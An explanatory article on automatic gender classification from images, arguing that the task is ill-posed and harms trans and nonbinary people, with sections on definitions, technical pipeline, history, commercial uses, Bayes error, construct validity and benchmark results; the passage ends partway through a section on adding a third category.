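# Inferring Gender from Appearance in Images: Why the Task Is Ill-Posed and How It Causes Harm

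## What gender classification from images is

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) is software that assigns a gender label to a person from an image, a video or a voice recording. For photographs, the label is nearly always "male" or "female". The software infers it from what the picture shows, whether a face or a whole clothed body, without asking the person. Computer scientists have built such systems since about 1990. Some products are designed specifically for this task, but general AI models that describe pictures now also produce gender labels.

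Critics argue that the task is ill-posed, a mathematical term for a problem without a single stable answer, because a photograph shows a person's appearance and gender is not a fact about appearance. They also argue that it harms people, especially transgender and nonbinary people, when someone acts on a wrong label. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on US regulation, classes gender prediction as "impossible AI" because it often relies on the assumption that gender is binary, static and biologically determined.

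Defenders of the software usually say it is accurate and useful. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models agree almost perfectly with human raters. When two people checked 648 images labelled by the team's own classifier, it had never labelled someone "male" whom they labelled "female", or the reverse. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, told its critics that attributes such as gender mostly help customers search photo catalogues.

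The human raters in that comparison were judging perceived gender, though, and that is only one of four things the label could refer to.

### Sex, gender identity, gender presentation and perceived gender

Sex is a classification based on bodily characteristics. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a consensus report by an expert panel for the US National Institutes of Health, lists these as external genitalia, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary sex characteristics. In Western countries, medical staff typically assign sex at birth by looking only at the external genitalia. A person's characteristics may not all be typical of the same sex, and the panel cites an estimate that 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait. Some countries let people change their legally recorded sex later.

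Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. Other people learn it only if the person tells them. A person is transgender if their gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, and cisgender if it corresponds to that sex. Nonbinary is an umbrella term for identities other than man and woman.

Gender presentation is how a person appears through clothing, hair, makeup and bearing. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) also include tone of voice, which a photograph does not record.

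Perceived gender is the gender an observer attributes to a person, in this case based on appearance. It depends on the observer as much as on the person, and it changes with the information the observer has. Dong and Wang give the example of a cisgender woman named Alex. Someone who reads her name may assume she is a man, while someone who meets her may assume she is a woman.

Two invented people show how the four can line up or come apart.

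| | How others learn it | Maria | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Birth record or medical examination | Female | Female |
| Gender identity | The person tells them | Woman | Nonbinary |
| Gender presentation | They look | Long hair, makeup, a dress | Short hair, no makeup, a loose shirt |
| Perceived gender | They ask the observer | Woman, to nearly everyone | Man, to a shop assistant who says "sir" |

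If software labels Maria's photograph "female", the label is right whichever row it refers to. But for Robin's photograph, "male" matches only the shop assistant's judgment, "female" matches the birth record, and neither matches how Robin identifies.

People outside a company often can't tell what its gender classifier is meant to predict. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, observe that companies typically publish no documentation on whether their tools classify gender identity or sex. AWS says more about Rekognition, its image-analysis service. It describes the output as a male/female prediction based on the physical appearance of a face in one image, and tells customers not to use it to determine gender identity. Its example is a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the service might label female. By that description, the label comes closest to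 perceived gender, with software in place of a human observer.

### From photograph to label

Technical accounts usually divide gender classification into four steps: detection, preprocessing, feature extraction and classification. The survey *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (Ng, Tay and Goi, 2012) lists these steps, and Quaresmini and Zanotti still described the same four in 2025. Both accounts omit two further steps, in which people choose the categories before any software runs and use the label afterwards.

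Papers can choose their gender categories with little discussion. Ng and colleagues explain their choice in one sentence, saying that the subject is male or female, so the task needs a classifier with two outputs. Girrbach and colleagues, who set out to label every person in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, used four categories: "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". "Mixed" means that several people of different genders are in view, and "unclear" means that the image shows no person or no gender cues, so a single person who is assigned a gender is still labelled either female or male.

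Next, a model called a person detector finds each person in the image and draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around them. Many older systems looked only for faces. Girrbach and colleagues ran the detector YOLO11 on their copy of the collection and got 276,824,258 boxes.

The software then crops the image to the box and adjusts the crop, for example by resizing it and evening out brightness and contrast. Face-based systems have often trimmed away hair and neck too. Girrbach and colleagues discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. That left 199,931,986 boxes.

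Feature extraction turns the cropped picture into numbers that a classifier can use. In early systems, engineers decided what to measure, such as the distance between two points on a face. A modern neural network learns its own features during training, when developers feed it labeled pictures and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. Developers call these labels the ground truth, regardless of where they came from.

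Girrbach and colleagues had three AI models label a sample of three million boxes, kept 100,000 on which the models agreed (for some "mixed" boxes, two out of three sufficed), and trained their classifier on most of these. It scored 97.2% on the part they had held back. That score slightly overstates the classifier's accuracy, since the labels came from the same three models and the team had mostly dropped the boxes on which the models disagreed. On two other collections, labeled by human annotators, the classifier scored 95% and 90% at telling male from female.

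The output is a label, usually with a confidence score. AWS's *detect-faces* reference page shows the full result for a sample photograph called MyFriend.jpg. It gives the position of the face, an age range of 32 to 48, a beard (confidence 86.2) and, under "Gender", the value "Male" with confidence 99.57. The last number measures how strongly the model favours "Male" over "Female", the only alternative, not the probability that the friend is a man. If the friend were nonbinary, the service would have no label for that, and the score could be just as high.

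Finally, someone acts on the label, or writes a program that does. A shop adds one to its count of male visitors, or an advertising screen changes its picture. Girrbach and colleagues used the labels only to compute statistics about the collection.

### The same job without a gender classifier

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it about a person's gender without needing a separate gender classifier. The three models that labelled the LAION sample were VLMs, and they picked one of the four categories for each box. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies the same method to AI-generated images. The researchers generated about 3.2 million images for the study. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy against human labels of perceived gender.

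A VLM can also assign gender in passing when it describes a picture. Girrbach and colleagues drew a red frame around one person at a time and asked a VLM called InternVL3 to describe that person. For one professional headshot, it wrote "a woman positioned against a plain background", then used "she" and mentioned long black hair and a dark blazer. The word "woman" gives the same kind of information as Rekognition's "Gender" field, as "a man" would in another caption, but without a confidence score. In two of the team's other published examples, the model instead wrote "a person", once for someone with short dark hair in a T-shirt and once for a speaker in a white robe and headscarf.

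The steps are still there but harder to see. The categories are now whatever words the model tends to use, and the developers of a captioning tool may never have decided that it should classify gender.

### Where the task came from

Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski built one of the earliest systems, SexNet, at the Salk Institute in California around 1990. They reduced photographs of faces to 30 by 30 pixels and used one neural network to compress the 900 values into 40. A second network took those 40 numbers and learned to output 1 for a male face and 0 for a female one. On 90 faces, the system misclassified 8.1%, compared with 11.6% for human judges, a difference of only about three faces. Golomb and colleagues already noticed that the task depends on fashions in makeup and hair.

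Later work mostly changed the features and the classifier. In their 2012 survey, Ng and colleagues describe one system that used 18 distances between points on the face and another that used 22. The second needed a human operator to mark the points by hand. Other researchers used the pixels directly, from images as small as 21 by 12. The systems still had the same two outputs, which by 2012 were usually called gender.

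All of this required labelled photographs, which researchers took from wherever they could. Ng and colleagues list a dozen public face datasets and note that none was designed for testing gender recognition. Most came from work on face recognition or detection. The widely used FERET dataset, with 14,126 images of 1,199 people, had no gender labels until other researchers published labels for 212 males and 199 females. In CAS-PEAL, a large Chinese dataset, each file name includes the person's gender. Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose images come from uncontrolled settings, has 10,256 male faces and 2,977 female ones.

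Early accuracy figures from such data may be too high. FERET's pictures have even lighting and no background clutter, and Ng and colleagues suspect that some researchers put photographs of the same person in both the training and test sets. If so, a system could score well by memorizing faces.

### What people use it for

Advertising is the best-known use. Ng and colleagues imagined a billboard that offers wallets to men and handbags to women, and reported that vending machines in Japan had already increased sales by recommending drinks based on customers' age and gender. Scientific American's *Can Gender Be Computed?* describes a Norwegian pizzeria where an advertising screen with a hidden camera showed salad to women and meat dishes to men. Customers found out when the software crashed and its code appeared on the screen.

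Audience counting needs the same equipment, but the owner keeps a tally instead of changing the display. In January 2026 Global News reported that Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating billboards near Toronto's Union Station that analysed the age and gender of passersby. According to Imprint, the University of Waterloo's student newspaper, snack machines at the university converted images of buyers into greyscale maps and estimated gender and age range from those. *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, found that the machines' cameras had captured identifiable facial images.

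Police and other investigators can use gender as a search term. Veritone's Track software finds people in video footage by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. It does not rely on faces, and The Marshall Project (2025) described it as a way for police departments to get around rules on facial recognition. Veritone demonstrated Track on footage ranging from subway stations to the January 6 riots, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

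Some uses appear in the literature mainly as proposals. Ng and colleagues suggested access control for places reserved for one gender, such as a train coach or a hostel, and surveillance systems that "assign a higher threat level to a specific gender". They also wanted robots to choose between "Mr." and "Miss" when addressing people. *Decoding faces* (Beretta, Voto and Rozera, 2024) adds entertainment, and Dong and Wang mention that gender labels may help blind people, who depend on image descriptions.

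Finally, researchers use the labels to compile statistics. Film scholars have compared the screen time of men and women, and people who study image generators have checked how often a prompt for a doctor produces someone who looks like a man. AWS recommends its gender labels for aggregate statistics, such as a count of female and male users on a social media platform, and advises against using them for decisions that affect an individual's rights, privacy or access to services. Some other companies have withdrawn their gender labels.

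## Why a photograph does not determine a person's gender

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the input, so that a tiny change in the data can't produce a completely different answer. A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed. For example, someone who knows the temperature along a metal bar can calculate how the heat will spread, but calculating the starting temperatures from the final ones is ill-posed, because a small measurement error can lead to a very different answer.

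Gender classification also works backwards, from a person's appearance to a fact about that person. The software is a function that takes an image, x, and returns a label, g. Which of Hadamard's conditions the task meets depends on what the label stands for.

| Target | Does an answer exist? | Does the image fix one answer? | Is the answer stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | Not for everyone, if the only labels are "male" and "female" | No | No. A new haircut can change the label while the identity stays the same |
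| Sex | For most people. For some intersex people it depends on which characteristic counts | No, though adult faces give strong evidence | No. The same person's face gives different evidence at 8 and at 25 |
| Perceived gender | Yes, once someone specifies the observers | Only as a split between observers | The split can shift gradually, but a single label jumps |

### Two people who look alike

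Robin, the invented nonbinary person with short hair and a loose shirt, could have an identical twin named Sam, a woman who has the same haircut and buys the same shirts. If the twins sat for passport photographs in the same booth, the two pictures might be impossible to tell apart. A function returns the same output for the same input, so it would mislabel at least one twin. Adding a "nonbinary" label wouldn't help, because the software would have to mislabel Sam to label Robin correctly.

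The argument holds if two people have different genders but photographs that the software cannot distinguish. They don't have to be twins, and with billions of people in the world, there are many such pairs.

When only two labels are available, neither is correct for Robin, whatever the photograph shows. A longer list would fix some of these cases, but Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that some people reject any classification by such labels, so no list contains a right answer for them.

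A classifier can be wrong about a few people and still be useful, so it matters how often even the best possible classifier would be wrong. Statistics has a formula for this minimum error rate.

### The lowest possible error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given problem. For gender it is:

E[1 − max_g P(g | x)]

Here P(g | x) is the proportion of people with gender g among everyone whose photograph would look like x. A classifier makes the fewest errors on that photograph by outputting the most common gender in the group. The max is the proportion of people who have that gender, so 1 minus the max is the proportion who get the wrong label. E is the average over all photographs, weighted by how common each kind is.

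Suppose 1,000 people look alike in their photographs, and 980 are women, 12 are nonbinary and 8 are men. The best single label is "woman", which is wrong for 2% of them. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), which uses the same formula, calls this error rate the "minimal inevitable error of any classifier".

More training data can't reduce the error below this minimum. It can help a model estimate the proportion more accurately, closer to the true 980 in 1,000, and a larger model may detect finer differences between pictures. But once the software outputs "woman" for this group, neither can reduce the error further, because the other 20 people look the same as the 980. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains that the minimum error depends on how much the classes overlap.

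Only a different input can lower it. A caption with the person's pronouns would split the 1,000 people into smaller groups, as would asking them their gender. A sharper photograph is also a different input, but it still shows only appearance.

For some image tasks, the lowest achievable error rate is very low. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which one system had a test error of 0.21%. But people who write a 7 usually want readers to see a 7, whereas a person may choose a haircut for reasons other than showing their gender.

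The minimum error rate for gender identity could also be low on average, since most people are cisgender and many of them look the way others expect. But an average does not show who is mislabeled. In the example, the best classifier has a 2% error rate because it labels the 980 women correctly every time and always mislabels the other 20 people. Guessing "man" or "nonbinary" now and then would lower its overall accuracy. The most accurate classifier possible therefore always mislabels people whose gender is uncommon for their appearance.

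### One person, two photographs

A gender classifier's label can change when the person's gender has not, which is a stronger objection to gender classification than its failure to meet Hadamard's third condition. Taken literally, that condition rules out every classifier with separate labels, including one that sorts cats from dogs, because the output has to jump from one label to the other somewhere.

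AWS's own example of the male actor in a wig and earrings is such a case. Facial surgery provides others. The clinical review *Facial Feminization Surgery* (2023) describes a test of neural networks on photographs of transgender women taken before and after surgery. The networks mislabelled about half of the earlier photographs, but labelled 97% of the later ones female. Many of the patients got two different labels, even though they were women in both sets of photographs and the sex on their original birth records was the same.

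Sex is also harder to judge from a child's face than from an adult's. In *Recognition and Sex Categorization of Adults' and Children's Faces*, Wild, Barrett and colleagues (2000) photographed children aged 7 to 10 and adults in their twenties, then cropped out the neck and as much of the hair as possible. Twenty university students sorted the faces into male and female. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, corrected for any tendency to favour one answer, the students scored 1.0 on the adults and 0.77 on the children. A boy whom strangers often take for a girl in his school photograph may be recognised as male by everyone at 25, though his sex has not changed.

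A person's gender identity can also change without changing how they look in a photograph. For example, someone may come to identify as nonbinary between two passport photographs that look almost the same.

Wild and colleagues also describe research on gender constancy, the understanding that a person's sex stays the same when their appearance changes. Preschoolers who do not yet understand this believe that a boy becomes a girl if he grows his hair and wears a dress. If the label is supposed to mean sex, software that relabels the actor when he puts on the wig makes the same mistake.

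### Sex as the target

One response is that the label should mean sex, and that developers should build software to ignore whatever people can easily change. Hast (2023) makes this case in *Sex Classification of Face Images using Embedded Prototype Subspace Classifiers*, arguing that people can choose their hair, makeup and facial hair to suit their gender but cannot change the geometry of their face, which is mostly a result of their sex. Engineers design face-recognition systems to recognise someone despite a new haircut, so the numbers these systems compute for a face should mainly reflect its geometry. Hast fed these numbers, 512 per face, into a simple classifier and got over 98% accuracy on several datasets.

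Much supports this view. It settles what the label means, and a face is part of a person's body in a way that it is not part of their sense of who they are. Adult faces also reveal a lot about sex, even without the hair. In *What's the difference between men and women?*, Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993) found that people could identify the sex of adults photographed in swimming caps with 96% accuracy. The researchers then measured 179 faces to see whether a formula could do as well. Twelve distances on the front of the face gave 85% accuracy, and 16 measurements, some three-dimensional, gave 94%.

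*Sex discrimination* (Bruce, Burton and colleagues, 1993) used laser scans to show that much of the difference between male and female faces lies in the nose, brow, chin and jaw, which stick out more in the average male face. People respond to such differences quickly. In *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals* (2026), brain activity began to match people's judgments of a face's sex about 86 milliseconds after a human face appeared.

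For most adult faces, a guess about sex is far more accurate than chance, but a face is still indirect evidence. An ordinary photograph shows a few secondary characteristics, such as a beard or the shape of a jaw, but not a person's genitals, chromosomes or gonads. The visible characteristics usually match the others. For some intersex people they don't, and then the right label depends on which characteristic someone decides to count.

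Hast's claim about geometry is also too strong, since surgeons change the geometry of faces. People don't judge sex from geometry alone, either. Bruce and colleagues found that participants did considerably worse on laser scans, which show only the shape of the head, than on photographs with the hair hidden. They concluded that eyebrows and skin texture probably matter too. Eyebrows depend partly on grooming, and Wild and colleagues admit they could not entirely remove this cue from their photographs.

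How closely face-recognition numbers follow sex is also uncertain. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems on pairs of pictures in which they had altered one face to look like a different sex or race. The systems classified some of these pairs as the same person when human judges would not, and the most accurate systems did so most often. If a system matches a face with its altered version, its numbers can't depend heavily on the features that make a face look male or female. They may still contain enough information about sex for a second classifier to use, as Hast's accuracy suggests.

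The 98% accuracy measures how often the software agrees with the datasets' labels. Hast took the labels "Male" and "Female" from the datasets and remarks that "the classification has already been done in some way". If a dataset lists a transgender woman as "Female", the software is counted as correct when it classifies her as female, although the label doesn't match the sex recorded at her birth. To find out how often the software gets sex right, someone would have to compare its results with medical or birth records.

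### Perceived gender depends on the observers

Perceived gender avoids some of these difficulties. An observer looking at a photograph has the same information as the software, so the answer does not depend on facts missing from the photograph. But different observers can give different answers.

Federici, Lepri and colleagues (2022), in *Male recognition bias in sex assignment based on visual stimuli*, asked 1,706 people to label 120 pictures of naked figures as male or female. Each figure combined parts of one man's body and one woman's. In the first experiment, with nearly 900 Italians, about 60% of the answers were "male" when a figure had an even mix of male and female features. A program that called all those figures male would disagree with the other 40% of answers. Even when observers could see the genitals, they called only 88% of figures with a penis male and 70% of figures with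 a vulva female. Observers would usually agree more about ordinary photographs, which are much easier to judge than these composites, but the experiment shows that the correct answer for perceived gender can be a split between male and female.

The split depends more on some traits of the observers than on others. Age matters a great deal, at least in childhood. In Wild and colleagues' experiment, the seven-year-olds did little better than guessing on the adult faces that the students found easy. Race matters too. Wild and colleagues used only white faces because earlier research had found that people sort faces by sex less efficiently when the faces are of a race other than their own. Federici and colleagues found no difference between male and female observers, and only a slight one by political views. Left-wing and centrist participants answered "female" 41% of the time, and right-wing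 participants 39%.

Most observers share some tendencies, so asking more people doesn't remove them. Gandolfo and Downing (2023), in *Asymmetric visual representation of sex from facial appearance*, cite a range of studies in which people tended to call a face male when its sex was unclear. In their own experiments, 98 students searched for one female face among male ones, or the reverse. Each extra face on the screen added 147 milliseconds to the search for a female face and 157 to the search for a male one. Gandolfo and Downing take this as a sign that the visual system treats "male" as the default and needs additional evidence to register "female". In *Male or Female?* (2021), participants rated two-thirds of the faces, some of them computer-morphed, towards the male end of a scale.

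If the target is perceived gender, this tendency is part of the answer, because it is how people perceive the faces. It becomes an error when someone treats the majority opinion as evidence of the pictured person's sex or identity.

A developer could make the task well-posed by asking a question with one answer, such as what proportion of Italian adults would say "woman" if they saw this photograph. That proportion could rise gradually over a series of pictures in which someone's hair grows longer, while a single label would switch suddenly. A model's confidence score doesn't give this proportion unless the developer has trained or adjusted the model to match the answers of many observers.

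But the answer then describes how people would react to a picture. Girrbach and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their labels reflect "perceived appearance, not true identity".

### What a high accuracy score measures

Accuracy is probably the most common defence of gender classifiers, and the scores are often high. Hast's survey of earlier work lists results from about 77% on two older face datasets to 98% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Benchmarks for newer models also include the task. *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of how well multimodal language models understand faces, includes the question "What is the gender of the person in this image?" with the options "Male", "Female", "Both" and "None of the above". The score measures how often a model's answers match the answer key, not how often they match the gender of the person pictured.

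Whether matching the answer key amounts to knowing the person's gender is a question of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines this as whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, and notes that it has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought an approach to measurement from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness. Nobody can directly observe socioeconomic status, for example, so researchers have to measure something observable as a stand-in, perhaps income. Income often works, but it fails for an artist with a low income and a lot of wealth. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms studied in fairness research come from this kind of mismatch, which people overlook when they start treating the stand-in as the thing itself. Software that claims to detect gender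 identity uses appearance as the stand-in.

They also distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether a measurement gives similar results for similar inputs. Software that labels every photograph of Robin "male" is reliable even though the label is always wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Gender classifiers do well on the simplest aspect, face validity, because most of their outputs look plausible. They do badly on content validity, which is whether a measure covers the substance of what it is meant to measure, because a photograph doesn't record a person's gender identity.

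A high accuracy score is evidence of convergent validity, meaning agreement with other measures of the same thing. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that if nobody has properly validated those other measures, agreement can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with any other tool's scores based on arrests, but both tools would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

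An annotator who labels photographs by looking at them is like the second arrest-based tool, and may even rely on the same visual information as the software. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (2021) added random patterns to a gender-neutral face and asked people and a neural network to sort the results into male and female. Comparing which patterns led to which answer showed that the people and the network had used similar information. So when an annotator and the software agree, as they often do, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right about the person in the picture.

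A classifier can be nearly perfect on a benchmark for a task that critics call impossible, partly because the lowest possible error depends on what g stands for in the formula. If g is the annotators' label, and annotators who see only the picture nearly always agree, the lowest possible error is close to zero and good software can approach it. If g is gender identity, the lowest possible error for the same photographs is higher, and improving on the benchmark does not reduce it.

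High accuracy shows that the software can stand in for those annotators, which is useful for estimating how people would perceive a large number of pictures. It also suggests that the label will match most people's identity, because most people look roughly as others expect. It doesn't show how well the software works for everyone else, including many transgender and nonbinary people, unless the benchmark includes them and they supplied their own labels. *From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024) analysed 50 papers on face and gender recognition and found that the field's emphasis on performance and accuracy hindered it from considering transgender and nonbinary identities.

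### Guessing from what is typical

A more technical defence is that engineers routinely solve ill-posed problems. Estimating distance from a single photograph is one, since a small car nearby can look the same as a large car further away. Software resolves the ambiguity by assuming that cars are their usual sizes. Mathematicians call adding such assumptions regularization, and a statistician might express them as a prior, a belief about what is likely before looking at the evidence. The results are often good enough to use.

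This is correct, so an ill-posed task can still be useful. But for gender, the prior is a belief about which genders are common in a population. *BOLT* (2025) writes the lowest possible error in a form that shows where this prior enters the calculation. For each class, the best classifier multiplies the proportion of the population in that class by how common the observed features are among its members, then picks the class with the highest result.

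Suppose a photograph shows someone in a hard hat with their face half turned away, and that 20% of men and 10% of women at work would look like this. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone is a man or a woman. If the population has equal numbers of each, the chance that the person is a man is 67%. For the same photograph, the chance is 95% on a building site where 90% of the workers are men. It is 18% on a training course where 90% of the students are women, so the best label there is "woman".

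A woman on the building site therefore gets the label "man" partly because most of her colleagues are men. This is a sound way to minimise the total number of errors, but the label adds nothing about her that couldn't be guessed from the staff list. If software mistakes a toy car for a distant real one, an engineer can find the error by measuring the distance, whereas someone could check the woman's gender by asking her. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that when one person misgenders another, the other can correct them, and they propose that gender classifiers should let people do the same.

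Developers may also build in a prior unintentionally. For example, the public dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild is about 78% male. Unless developers correct for this imbalance, a model trained on the dataset will tend to favour "male" for unclear faces, regardless of the gender mix of the people it is used on.

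## Two categories and the people they leave out

A gender classifier with two outputs has to give one of them to everybody. In a typical neural network, the last layer produces two raw scores for each picture, f for "female" and m for "male". A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(female) = e^f / (e^f + e^m)

P(male) = e^m / (e^f + e^m)

The two probabilities always sum to 1, so the larger one is never below 0.5. The software outputs the label with the larger probability. It can leave a person unlabelled only if a developer adds a rule that lets it abstain.

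The formula also discards information, because P(female) equals 1 / (1 + e^(m − f)) and so depends only on the difference between the two scores. Someone with a full beard and bright lipstick might score 6 on both, while a blurred figure in the distance might score 0 on both. Both get 0.5, although the first picture has strong cues of both kinds and the second has none.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, found this arithmetic in products from two US companies, Kairos and Clarifai. Kairos returned a "femaleConfidence" of 0.00001 next to a "maleConfidence" of 0.99999. Clarifai gave a picture of a young woman next to a statue scores of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, so a difference of about 0.00003 decided the label.

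### Gender in the research behind the software

Product designers could have taken the two categories from almost any paper in the field. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition and found 58 papers on gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017. Some were about classifying gender, and others used it to test a more general method. Keyes read each paper for signs of three assumptions.

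| Assumption | Papers focused on gender | Papers using gender as a test case | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: there are exactly two genders | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable: a person's gender cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological: gender lies in visible features of the body | 82.1% | 40% | 60.3% |

The first row is the most reliable. We counted a paper as binary if it said that gender has two categories, or if it labeled people as male and female without mentioning that anything might be missing. Of the papers, 55 met this definition, and the other three didn't say how they defined gender.

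The figure for immutability depends more on interpretation. In one clear case, researchers wrote of a photograph tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" They did not consider that the person might be a trans woman. But Keyes also counted a paper because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", which is weaker evidence. The physiological share is lower partly because many of the test-case papers hardly discussed gender. Some others relied on different aspects of appearance, such as lipstick.

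Keyes also read 12 human-computer interaction papers that used this kind of software, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people. One compared the software's labels with how Twitter users described themselves. Of 2,433 users whose profiles contained a word such as "wife" or "mom", the software labelled 82% female. Of 2,033 with a word such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% male. These rates are well below typical benchmark scores, though some profile pictures may not have shown the user.

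### Photographs labelled by the people in them

Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten commercial image-analysis services, eight of which had a gender classifier. All eight classifiers had two outputs. Seven services labeled them male and female, and Clarifai labeled them "masculine" and "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance".

For the second part of the study, the researchers collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that users had put on their own posts. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face, at least three-quarters visible. They sent the photographs to five services, but Google's had no gender classifier, so the results come from the other four. The table gives the true positive rate, the share of each group that a service labelled correctly. "Female" counted as correct for women and trans women, and "male" for men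 and trans men.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The researchers didn't need to run the software to get the last column. People who use these three hashtags identify as having no gender or as something other than simply a man or a woman, so neither label is correct for them.

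The other columns are measurements, and they vary a lot between companies. Amazon's service labelled 134 of the 350 trans men female. Clarifai did best on trans men and worst on trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their models on few pictures of trans people, or only on pictures of those who look the way others expect men and women to look.

Amazon's software labelled a shirtless trans man female, although his chest surgery scars were visible. Microsoft's software mislabelled a bearded trans man holding up a syringe in a photo whose caption said he was back on testosterone. A person familiar with trans communities would probably have understood both pictures.

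Hashtags are imperfect labels. Many posts had more than one hashtag, some people under #man may be trans, and trans men who post selfies under #transman may not look like trans men in general, so the exact rates could differ in another sample. But imprecise hashtags seem unlikely to have produced the 27-percentage-point gap between men and trans men.

### What has changed since 2019

Researchers now discuss nonbinary people more often, but most of their software still has only two gender categories. *Gender in Pixels* (Beretta, 2024) is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. Searches in August and December 2023 found 503 records, from which Beretta kept 65 computer vision papers that acknowledged more than two genders. Even among these papers, which should be the field's most inclusive, only six tried to classify gender beyond the binary, while ten used or recommended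 self-reported gender.

Many of the 65 papers acknowledged nonbinary people and then left them out. Twelve said the task made including them unfeasible, often because they were testing a model or dataset that had no nonbinary label. Seven lacked data, three had too few nonbinary people for reliable statistics, and six gave no reason. Datasets that omit nonbinary people can thus lead later studies to omit them too.

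The two labels were still in use in 2026. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) studied gender stereotypes in 8,100 AI-generated pictures and used a program called DeepFace to label each one "Man" or "Woman". The paper states that these labels refer to perceived presentation, not self-identified gender.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general AI models that handle images, sound and text. The models labelled gender with 95.4% to 98.8% accuracy on pictures from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos made for fairness testing. On a second version of the collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two others scored between 94.4% and 97.5%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 48.8%, about chance level. But the prompts allowed only two answers for gender, and the paper reports accuracy for female and male people, with no separate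 figures for trans or nonbinary people.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Instagram test on models from 2025 or 2026, so how often these models mislabel trans women and men is largely unknown. They may well do better than the 2019 services, since they were trained on far more pictures, but a score of 98% on two groups doesn't show that they do.

Better test data is becoming available. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all collected with consent. Participants reported their pronouns, in six categories, instead of their gender. Researchers could use this to check whether a model's "he" or "she" matches the pronouns a person reported, although pronouns don't reveal whether someone is trans.

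### How 98% accuracy can hide most of the errors

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier works for small groups, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 people. It correctly labels 99% of the cisgender people and 70% of the trans women and men, but it has no label for nonbinary people.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
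| Cisgender people | 98,400 | 99% | 97,416 | 984 |
| Trans women and men | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| Nonbinary people | 600 | 0% | 0 | 600 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 98.1% | 98,116 | 1,884 |

The software is 98.1% accurate overall but wrong about 900 of the 1,600 trans and nonbinary people, or 56%. They make up 1.6% of the population but nearly half of the people it misclassifies.

Overall accuracy also gives developers little reason to fix this. If they raised accuracy for trans women and men from 70% to 99%, the software would make 290 fewer errors and the overall score would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. They could get the same increase by improving accuracy for cisgender people from 99% to 99.3%. If the benchmark left out all 1,600 trans and nonbinary people, the score would be 99% without any change to the software.

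Keyes argues that an error rate which falls disproportionately on one group is discrimination, even though every algorithm makes errors and trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes adds that trans people already meet the same kind of error in many other systems. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would at least make the problem visible. Fixing it requires changing what the software can output, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

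### A third category

Softmax works with three scores as well as with two, so a developer can add "nonbinary" as a third label. The software can then correctly label some of the people whom a two-label classifier always gets wrong. For *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), researchers assembled a racially balanced collection of faces that included LGBTQ people and a second collection of nonbinary people's faces, and trained several classifiers to recognise the third class.

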